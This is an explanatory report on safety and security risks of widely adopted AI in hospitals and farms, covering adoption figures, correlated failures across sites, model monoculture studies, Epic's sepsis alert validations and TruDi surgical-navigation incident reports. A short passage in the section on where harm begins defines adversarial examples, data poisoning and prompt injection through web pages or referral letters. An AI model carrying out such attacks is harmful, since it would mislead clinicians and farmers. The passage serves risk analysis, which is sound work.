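# Security and safety threats from wide adoption of AI in health care and agriculture

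## How wide adoption of AI creates new kinds of harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) in health care and agriculture ranges from statistical models that estimate a hospital patient's risk of getting worse to chatbots that answer a farmer's question about a diseased leaf. Developers usually test these systems at a few sites before selling them widely. When thousands of hospitals or farms then adopt the same product, harms can appear that the early trials were unlikely to reveal. One faulty model can fail at every site on the same day. Attackers also have good reason to target a system with that many users, and people who have relied on it for years may no longer be able to notice its errors.

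These harms raise the policy question of whether safety, security and explainability should be required of AI systems in every sector and at every stage from design to use, or whether each sector can set its own requirements.

### How many hospitals and farms use AI

The fullest official figures on adoption are for American hospitals. Using the American Hospital Association's survey, Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) found in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Predictive AI here means software inside the electronic patient record that sorts patients into classes or gives each a risk score. In 2024, 96% of the largest hospitals used it, compared with 59% of those with fewer than 100 beds.

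Among hospitals with predictive AI, 80% ran models from the company that sold them their record system. The market-leading record vendor served 1,197 of the 2,080 hospitals in the 2024 sample, and 90% of its customers had predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals with any other vendor. Its customers may not all run the same models, but a fault in a popular one could affect many wards at once. Although 79% of hospitals with predictive AI monitored at least some models after installation, only 58% monitored all or most of them.

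Generative AI, which produces text or images on request, arrived later. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had it in their record systems and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year, according to a *JAMA Network Open* study described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*, from the same publication, covers a 2025 survey of 233 health systems in which 88% used AI internally, while 17% had a mature governance structure and a fully formed strategy for it.

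AI adoption is harder to measure on farms because official statistics track precision agriculture, a category that includes satellite-guided steering, drones and robotic milking, much of which needs no AI. The US Department of Agriculture's *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) reports that 22% of US farms used precision agriculture in 2025, down from 27% in 2023.

Surveys of AI use itself give widely different results. CropLife's *Bushel's 2026 State of the Farm Report Examines Early AI Use* covers a report by Bushel, which sells software to the farm trade. In it, 14% of more than 1,400 US and Canadian farmers said they were using AI tools on the farm. Hirtzer (2026), in *Farmers Are Embracing AI More Than Any Other Tech, McKinsey Says*, gives McKinsey's estimate that 17% of the world's farmers use generative AI for farm tasks. RFD News' *Farm AI Adoption Grows While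 Trust Questions Remain* gives a figure of 75%, but this includes everyone who has used a tool such as ChatGPT to support the business. Nearly half of those people, or roughly a third of all respondents, do so at least weekly. That is close to the figure in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, which reports that 35% of US workers in farming, forestry, fishing and hunting used generative AI for their jobs in the second quarter of 2026. That rate has moved between 27% and 38% since mid-2024 with no steady rise. Regular use by somewhere between a seventh and a third of farmers would fit most of these numbers.

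### Safety, security and explainability

Suppose software controls the valves on an irrigated field, and the field floods. If silt on a sensor caused the software to classify wet soil as dry, the flood is a failure of safety, which means freedom from unacceptable harm when a system fails or when people use it as intended, with no attacker involved. If someone used a stolen password to open the valves, it is a failure of security, which means a system's resistance to people or programs that try to misuse, alter or disable it. If the grower cannot find out which of the two happened, the system lacks explainability, the degree to which a person can learn why a system gave a particular output.

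Official definitions of safety and security can be narrower. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with other US agencies and agencies from six allied countries, limits safety to physical safety around machinery, and security to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The wider sense suits medicine better, because bad advice can injure a patient even when there is no moving machinery.

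Explainability differs from the other two in that its absence prolongs a failure, such as a flooded field, rather than causing it. CISA lists longer recovery times, harder troubleshooting and difficulty with auditing among the effects of a system whose decisions nobody can trace.

### Where harm begins

US guidance for critical infrastructure, which legally includes both health care and food and agriculture, sorts AI risks by origin. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, sets out the three categories that CISA issued in December 2023.

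An *attack using AI* is one that the attacker plans, automates or enlarges with AI, for example by generating messages that trick staff into giving up passwords. The victim doesn't need to own any AI, so a hospital that has never bought a predictive model is as exposed to a well-written fraudulent email as one that has bought many.

*Attacks targeting AI systems* are aimed at the model or at what goes into it. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong, such as a scan with pixel changes too small for a radiologist to notice. In data poisoning, an attacker plants false or altered items in the training data to change what the model learns. In prompt injection, an attacker places text where a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, will read it, perhaps in a web page or a referral letter, so that the model treats the text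 as an instruction. Judging how much any of these attacks matters requires a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. For example, one attack may require access to a hospital's image archive, while another requires only an email address.

*Failures in AI design and implementation* can occur without an attacker. A common cause is dataset shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The shift may come from a new scanner, an older group of patients, or a crop variety missing from the training photographs. The usual safeguard is external validation, which tests the model on patients, fields or sites that were not used to build it.

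The three categories leave out a harm that builds up more slowly, in the people who work with the system. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement would have been better. CISA warns that operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information whenever the AI misses it, and can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. False alarms also distract operators and wear down their attention. Hospitals and farms count on people to catch the software's mistakes, so when those people become less attentive or less skilled, every other kind of failure becomes more dangerous, whether or not an attacker caused it.

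Official assessments do not show how likely these harms are. An October 2023 executive order required federal agencies to assess AI risks in each critical sector. GAO found that none of the 17 assessments fully evaluated the level of risk, which requires both the size of a harm and its probability, and only one included a likelihood. The agencies had 90 days to do the work, and CISA officials pointed to a shortage of historical data.

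That shortage makes it important to distinguish between kinds of evidence. A laboratory attack proves that a failure is possible under laboratory conditions. Records from hospitals and farms can show that a failure happened in use, but they also have limits. For example, an adverse event report to a regulator may identify a device involved in an injury or malfunction, but it does not prove that the device was the cause.

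### Why scale matters: 1,000 farms

If 1,000 farms each use an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing in a given season, an average of 10 farms will have a failure each season, whether the failures are independent or share a single cause. The average therefore does not measure the risk of correlated failure, in which many users' systems fail at once because they share a model, an input or a supplier.

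The difference lies in the spread around the average. Write *n* for the number of farms, *p* for each farm's chance of failure and *r* for the correlation between any two farms, which here runs from 0 (one farm's failure carries no information about another's) to 1 (they always fail together). Each farm contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of farms adds *r* times that amount. For the total number of failures this gives:

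variance = *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical season strays from the average. It is about 3 at *r* = 0, where the great majority of seasons have between 4 and 16 failures, and about 32 at *r* = 0.1. At *r* = 1 it is about 100, because all 1,000 farms fail together in one season out of 100 and none fail in the other 99.

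Even an average correlation of 0.1 between pairs of farms can mean that hundreds fail together. This correlation can arise if 316 of the 1,000 farms buy from a single supplier, whose system fails for all of them or for none, while the other 684 fail independently. In 99 seasons out of 100, about 7 farms would fail each season, and in the remaining season about 323 would fail.

Small trials are poor at detecting failures that are linked across farms. If 20 farms test a system for one season and each has a 1% chance of failure, the trial has an 18% chance of seeing at least one failure when failures are independent, but only a 1% chance when they are fully linked. Adding farms does not help in the linked case, since a one-season trial on all 1,000 farms would still have a 99% chance of seeing no failures. Detecting linked failures takes more seasons or a deliberate search for the conditions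 under which the shared part breaks.

None of this raises the expected number of failures, and sharing may lower it. A supplier with thousands of customers can afford better testing, which might cut *p* to 0.5%. With *r* = 1, the expected number is then 5 a season, but the failures come 1,000 at a time, once in 200 seasons on average. Whether farmers should accept that trade-off depends on how they would cope with the bad season. Neighbours, insurers and repair crews can absorb ten failures in a year, but 1,000 at once would overwhelm them all.

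Institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors (*r* = 1) only if they also give it the same input. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) restates a common view that leaves out this second condition. Two hospitals with identical software see different patients, so on an ordinary day their mistakes occur in different cases. The correlation rises when something common to all sites changes, such as a software update or a new way of coding diagnoses. It is close to 1 when everyone receives the same output, as with the AI monsoon forecasts sent to 38 million farmers.

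### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Researchers call reliance on one model "algorithmic monoculture", after fields planted with a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised the problem in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

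Copies of one model share most of their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of two runs of the same language model on forecasting questions, ranging from 0.59 for the Llama family to 0.83 for Mistral. By the variance formula, ten forecasters whose errors have correlation *r* are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9*r*) independent ones, or about 1.4 when *r* is 0.68. A market of ten honest copies was right 67.6% of the time, and a single copy was right 70.2% of the time. That gap is within the margin of error, so the safest reading is that the nine extra copies did not improve accuracy.

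A hospital that buys a second AI product as a safeguard against the first one's errors could unknowingly get one that makes many of the same errors, even if it uses a different model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing among the three wrong answers. In a larger set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer in more than 99% of the cases where both erred,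 although the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were random and independent. Some of the agreement between models is surely deserved, since any competent reader would rank a weak application low. The medical equivalent would be a patient whom every hospital's software scores as low risk, rightly or wrongly.

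Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), who did much of the earlier work, raise a serious objection to these measurements in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that one can't call agreement between models excessive without first saying how much to expect. If all questions are equally hard, two unconnected models that are each right 80% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model gets 60% of the rest right, the figure rises to 76%, even though the models are still unconnected. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in the data that Kim's team had used, the apparent excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

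Their second experiment complicates that result. The researchers have to estimate each question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if the models are all alike, a shared blind spot looks the same as a hard question. They found almost no excess correlation when they analyzed only OpenAI's models, but it appeared as they added other companies' models for comparison. They conclude that they cannot tell whether the 72 models in the main dataset are independent or so similar that the method cannot detect it. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

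This dispute affects how a hospital or farm cooperative should respond more than how much danger it faces. If every available model misses the same unusual infection, patients with that infection go undiagnosed everywhere, however the shared error is explained. A second model from another supplier would help only if the first one's errors come from its particular data or design. If the case is hard for any model, a further test or a specialist's time would be a better use of the money. The studies can't be used to estimate *r* for either sector, because they measured the correlation between wrong answers on tasks involving exam questions, CVs and forecasts, which is different from the correlation between farm failures.

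### An early warning about farm AI

Some of these concerns were published before chatbots became common. In February 2022, Asaf Tzachor and four colleagues, from the University of Cambridge, the agricultural research consortium CGIAR and other institutions, published an analysis of the risks of farm AI in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They had no body of accidents with farm AI to study, so they anticipated risks by reasoning from the history of farm technology, research in other fields and cyberattacks on food companies. The attacks they cite, on the meat processor JBS and the grain supplier NEW Cooperative in 2021, are evidence that criminals will target the food supply, but not evidence about AI.

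Tzachor and his colleagues group the risks into three kinds. The first comes from data. Research has concentrated on wheat, rice and corn, so a model may give bad advice on cassava or sorghum, or on the mixed planting that many Indigenous farmers practise. The second comes from narrow goals and unequal adoption. A system that maximises yield may harm soil and wildlife, and smallholders, who work about 475 million of the world's 570 million farms, may be shut out of the benefits or tied to products they do not fully understand. The third comes from deployment at scale. If the same algorithms control watering and fertilising across vast areas of one genetically uniform crop, a model error or a badly calibrated sensor could over-fertilise all of it and cause large-scale crop failure. They also worry that farms will come to depend on a few machine-learning platforms, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch.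 This argument is weaker, because those are toolkits for building models, and two farms whose software came from the same toolkit can still run different models. However, a security flaw in the toolkit could expose both farms.

Their proposals include data cooperatives, through which farmers would own and control their records, and adding ecologists and rural anthropologists to design teams. They also want new systems to start in "digital sandboxes", closely supervised sites where a failure does little damage, and then move to ordinary farms in stages. The worked example above suggests that sandboxes are suited to catching faults that show up on any farm, such as a sprayer that misjudges distance, but are much less likely to catch a rare fault that strikes every farm in the same season.

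Later evidence most strongly supports the warning about unequal adoption. *The state of digitalisation in EU agriculture* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), surveyed 1,444 farmers in nine countries and found higher adoption on larger farms and on those with better internet connections or specialised training. The farmers were also selective about sharing data, mainly because of concerns about privacy, security and control, which supports the earlier paper's point about trust.

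The evidence on scale is less clear. The paper predicted that AI would spread rapidly through farm machinery and decision systems, but the share of farms that USDA reports as using precision agriculture fell between 2023 and 2025. Meanwhile, many farmers have turned to general chatbots, which would have been hard to foresee in 2022. Farms may therefore share a point of failure in a model that was not built for farming, though a chatbot's errors would affect a farm only if the farmer acted on them. Research on shared errors makes the proposed mechanism more plausible, but it comes from tests of language models. The adoption surveys count farms that use AI, not farms that depend on the same model.

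## A sepsis alarm that performed worse in hospitals than its developer reported

Epic Systems, which sells electronic patient record software, supplies American hospitals with an AI model whose score warns of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals had it by 2021. That year, University of Michigan researchers published a large external validation, which found the model much less accurate than Epic had reported. No attacker was involved, so this is a safety failure. The evidence comes from the records of real patients.

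Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Dutta and colleagues cite research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. Doctors often struggle to recognise sepsis in time because fever, low blood pressure and failing kidneys have many other causes.

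### From patient record to alert

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each piece of patient information by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) lists the inputs as demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Epic set the weights using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

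The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score at or above it triggers an alert. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. At one hospital that the journalist Aquino describes, a pop-up appears at a score of 6 in the emergency department and 8 on the wards. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but interrupts staff more often about patients who don't have it.

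### What the 2021 validation found

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%).

They first measured how well the score ranks patients. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. It is not the share of patients the model classifies correctly. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC at Michigan was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own information sheet.

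The AUC summarises performance across all possible thresholds. To see what staff would face in practice, the researchers used a threshold of 6, which Michigan Medicine had chosen. The counts below are either taken from their figures or calculated from them by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

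Sensitivity, the share of septic patients who triggered an alert, was 33% (843 of 2,552). Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who triggered none, was 83%. The positive predictive value, the share of alerted patients who had sepsis, was only 12% (843 of 6,971). The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who did not have sepsis, was 95%, which is only slightly higher than the 93% of all patients who did not have sepsis.

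### Why most alerts are false

A septic patient at Michigan was about twice as likely to trigger an alert as a patient without sepsis (33% against 17%). But there were 14 patients without sepsis for every one who had it, so false alerts outnumbered true ones by about seven to one. Write *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity and *b* for the base rate, the share of patients who have the condition. Then:

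positive predictive value = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)]

If half of the patients had sepsis, about 66% of alerts would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. Even a much better model, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would be wrong in nearly two out of three alerts at Michigan's base rate.

False alerts take up staff time. The score triggered an alert in 18% of hospitalisations. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case of sepsis even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If they reassessed patients every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need to evaluate 109 patients to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

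Clinicians may start to dismiss alarms because so many have been false, a problem called alert fatigue. A user of the Epic system told MedCity News (2021) that sepsis warnings appeared two or three times a day and distressed nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing a patient. This is one person's account, and Wong and colleagues measured how many alerts the score would produce, not whether staff stopped responding to them.

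An alert is most useful when clinicians would otherwise have treated the patient late. Wong and colleagues found 183 septic patients who triggered an alert and did not receive antibiotics within three hours of onset, or one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert. Of the 1,709 septic patients without an alert, 60% received timely antibiotics and about 680 did not. The score therefore flagged only about a fifth of the patients whose treatment was late.

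### Why the score did worse than reported

Much of the gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices vary and clinicians miss some cases, so the model learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. Wong and colleagues used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

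The inputs made this problem worse because they could include signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis. A doctor who suspects it may order a blood culture and start antibiotics, and the model then uses records of that treatment to calculate its score. Researchers call this label leakage. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for it in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. The AUC was 0.87 when the analysis included every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when it included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When it also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Records contain less information at that early stage, which may explain part of the drop, but the result suggests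 that the score largely reflected what clinicians already suspected.

An alarm that depends on clinicians' orders can also give false reassurance. Prasad (2023) points out that some algorithms, depending on how they handle missing data, could indicate a low risk simply because nobody ordered the tests. Such an algorithm could miss the patients who most need an alarm, those whom nobody suspects of having sepsis.

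Dataset shift is another likely cause, since Epic's training data came from only three health systems and ended in 2015. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A score that works at one hospital can therefore fail at another even when neither has changed the software.

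Wong and colleagues also criticised the model's opacity, while Epic said that its customers had "complete transparency". Both could be right, because customers can see documents that outsiders cannot. Even with a full list of inputs and weights, a hospital would still need to compare the scores with what happened to its patients to learn how often the alerts are right on its own wards. Michigan already had a licence for the model when Singh, who chaired its committee on machine learning, became interested in how little vendors disclosed about their tools' performance.

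### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. It said a higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms for ward doctors and nurses. Epic added that the model would likely have identified the 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

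Hospitals can trade false alarms against missed cases by changing the threshold, as Epic says, but a threshold of 6 is within the range Epic recommends. The choice of threshold also doesn't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. A higher threshold would still have missed the two-thirds of septic patients who triggered no alert at 6. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated its system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients.

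In 2022 Epic released a second version that addressed several of the criticisms. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it on Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition that combines suspected infection with new organ dysfunction. Hospitals can retrain the model on their own patients' data.

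*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it to local data. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which is consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same sites. Label leakage also seems to be a smaller problem, because the new version's AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers measured it against the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis.

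Most alerts were still false. With thresholds set to catch 60% of septic patients, 13% to 26% of alerted patients had sepsis. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, and a specificity of 96%, yet four out of five alerted patients there did not have sepsis, because only about 2% of its patients developed it. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's setting could receive far too many alerts or miss many more patients.

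The high AUCs also call for some caution. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the model on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham health system in Massachusetts, without showing the scores to staff. The overall AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, but 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom the decision is harder, the AUC was 0.75.

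Results also depend on whether researchers judge a whole hospital stay or each prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version without local tuning at three Boston-area hospitals (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026 preprint). Judged by the highest score in each stay, it had an AUC of 0.86 and produced six false alerts for each true one. When they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences during a shift.

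Hospitals often mute alerts for some hours after the first one to reduce their number, and the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues recommends doing so. But in a simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, muting for eight hours lowered the AUC to 0.53. An early false alert can suppress a later one that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis. Hospitals that mute alerts therefore need to check which ones they lose.

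Even a correct alert may come later than clinicians would have begun treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The median warning in the study by Tuttle and colleagues came two hours before patients met that definition.

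### Evaluations that report a benefit

Whether an alarm helps patients depends on who receives it and what they do next, which accuracy figures don't measure. MetroHealth ran a randomised trial of Epic's sepsis warnings in its emergency department before the second version existed. Siwicki reports in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes, without an increase in harmful interventions such as excess fluids. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as the clinicians treating the patient. A model that ranks patients imperfectly can still help if its warnings reach people who can speed up treatment.

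A larger recent result comes from a different Epic score, the Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk that a patient will get worse from any cause. RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey set it to notify rapid response teams automatically when a patient reached the highest risk level. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas Health AI system cuts patient deaths by 18%* reports that the death rate among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The 18% in the headline is the drop in the risk-adjusted odds of death. Rapid response teams saw patients during 37.5% of these hospital stays, up from 25.3%.

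Before the change, nearly one in four of these patients died, so a team answering an alert was much more likely to find someone in danger than a nurse answering a typical sepsis warning. This high base rate helps explain why such a system might work. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes the result as an association, and other changes in care during the rollout could account for part of it.

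Another way to raise the base rate is to score only people with suspected infection. *An artificial intelligence (AI) tool achieved high diagnostic accuracy* (Cheng, 2026) covers a sepsis tool that researchers tested only on adults in this group. It was highly accurate for them, but a tool used this way cannot help a patient whose infection nobody has suspected.

### The models still in use

Sepsis is even rarer in children, which makes it harder to predict. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* covers a study of 166,943 emergency visits at eight New York sites, 189 of which involved sepsis. Epic's paediatric model identified 36% of those cases, and only 22% of those among Black children. Just 3% of its alerts were correct. Its negative predictive value was 99%, but a model that never gave an alert would have done at least as well, because about 99.9%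 of the visits did not involve sepsis. The researchers warned that hospitals might be falsely reassured when the model gave no alert. Epic replied that the study and the model used different criteria for sepsis, and it pointed to a 2025 study in which children in Atlanta received fluids faster after their hospital adopted the model.

For adults, the 2021 result no longer describes Epic's current product. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a meta-analysis that found an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, and Epic objected that most of the studies included had tested its first-generation models. The objection is reasonable, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second, according to figures Epic gave to Wong and colleagues. The four-site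 study did not measure whether the second version reduces deaths.

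## Surgical navigation with added AI, and what incident reports can show

Hospital records for every patient scored by Epic's sepsis alarm let researchers count its successes as well as its errors. For many AI medical devices, the main public evidence is incident reports, which leave out the times the device worked. A prominent example is the TruDi Navigation System, which helps ear, nose and throat surgeons guide instruments through the sinuses. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News, found that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received many more reports of problems with the device after its maker added machine learning in 2021. Nobody alleges an attack, so the dispute is about safety. The reported injuries happened in real operations, but no one has established that AI contributed to them.

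### How TruDi works and what the AI does

The sinuses are close to the eyes, the brain and the arteries that supply it. TruDi shows the surgeon where the tip of an instrument is on a scan taken before the operation. The summary of the version cleared in 2023, republished from FDA records by the consultancy Innolitics, describes how it works. A pad generates a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The software uses that current to calculate the tip's position ten times a second. Staff use a probe to match the patient's face to the scan, so that the software can show the tip in the right place. A tracker on the forehead corrects for head movement. In simulated use, the average error was 1.2 mm.

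None of these steps requires AI. Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced the machine-learning feature in 2021. According to a company post cited by Reuters, the software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

By this account, the AI labels anatomy and plans a route, while magnetic tracking locates the instrument. Yet most of the injury reports allege that TruDi misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were. A badly labelled artery could still mislead a surgeon, and an update that adds AI could introduce an ordinary programming error into the position display. The reports do not distinguish between these possibilities.

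### Do more reports mean more harm?

In the roughly three years that TruDi was on the market before the update, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since the update, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions or other adverse events, which describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025. Cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. All of these reports are unconfirmed.

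Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and either TruDi or its AI.

The number of reports depends on three things. Write *N* for the number of operations in a year, *h* for the chance that an operation involves a problem, and *q* for the chance that someone reports it. Then:

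expected reports per year = *N* × *h* × *q*

Reports rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than 3 a year to about 25. If the number of operations tripled and staff became three times as likely to report a problem, that would explain the whole rise with no change in *h*, the chance of a problem in each operation. If operations doubled and reporting habits stayed the same, *h* would have more than quadrupled. The FDA's reports don't show the number of operations, *N*, or the chance that a problem is reported, *q*.

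The injury figures have the same weakness. If surgeons had used TruDi equally often and reported injuries equally reliably throughout the seven years, and the risk had not changed, there would be about a 2% chance that no more than one of the 11 injuries fell in the first three years. If annual use had instead tripled after the update, the chance would be about 32%, so the pattern would not be surprising.

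Use of TruDi plausibly grew because it was a new product, but the amount of growth is unknown. American surgeons perform more than 250,000 sinus operations a year, according to *Microdebrider complications in sinus surgery*, but the reports don't include the share that involves TruDi. A 2023 recall covered 141 units but gave no figure for how often surgeons used them.

Reporting habits are also hard to measure. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain incidents to the FDA's database, known as MAUDE, while doctors and patients may choose to. Many incidents probably go unreported. *Adverse events related to accessory devices used during ureteroscopy*, which examined MAUDE reports about urology equipment, concluded that nobody can use such data to calculate reliably how often problems occur. Incidents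 can also be overcounted, because the FDA sometimes receives several reports about the same one. Publicity can prompt more reports too. The 2023 recall notice, for example, asked TruDi's customers to report any problems to the company.

The reports also don't show whether the AI function was in use. A surgeon has to choose two points before the software can plan a path, so some operations may have used only the magnetic tracking. The kinds of injury don't show whether the AI was used either. *Complications Associated with Microdebriders in Otolaryngology Procedures from 2011 to 2021* also found cerebrospinal fluid leaks, arterial injuries and navigation malfunctions in reports about a rotating cutting tool.

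Sales figures would help with the first gap. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer* compares the FDA's reports with yearly US sales obtained from the manufacturer. A fair test of TruDi would need the number of operations with each software version and system logs showing when surgeons used the path planner. It would also need to account for other changes, such as the 2023 version's support for additional instruments.

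### A software fault the FDA did identify

One TruDi fault has an official explanation. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that in September 2023 Acclarent told customers to stop using two models of curette, a scraping instrument, with TruDi until they had installed new software. The faulty version, 2.3.1, showed the tip of the curette in the wrong place. The FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change" and listed the possible harms as longer surgery, cerebrospinal fluid leaks, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull.

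The recall is better evidence than the rise in reports for the claim that a change to TruDi's software can mislead a surgeon about an instrument's position. The recall record doesn't mention AI, so it isn't evidence that machine learning caused the fault. The recall also doesn't explain the two patients' strokes, because the fault involved curettes and both patients' lawsuits concern balloon procedures.

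### The two lawsuits

Erin Ralph had a balloon sinuplasty in Fort Worth, Texas, in June 2022. In this operation, a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. She alleges in her lawsuit that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, Marc Dean, and that an injured carotid artery led to a clot and a stroke. Donna Fernihough had the same procedure with the same surgeon in May 2023. According to her suit, a carotid artery "blew" during the operation and she had a stroke that day.

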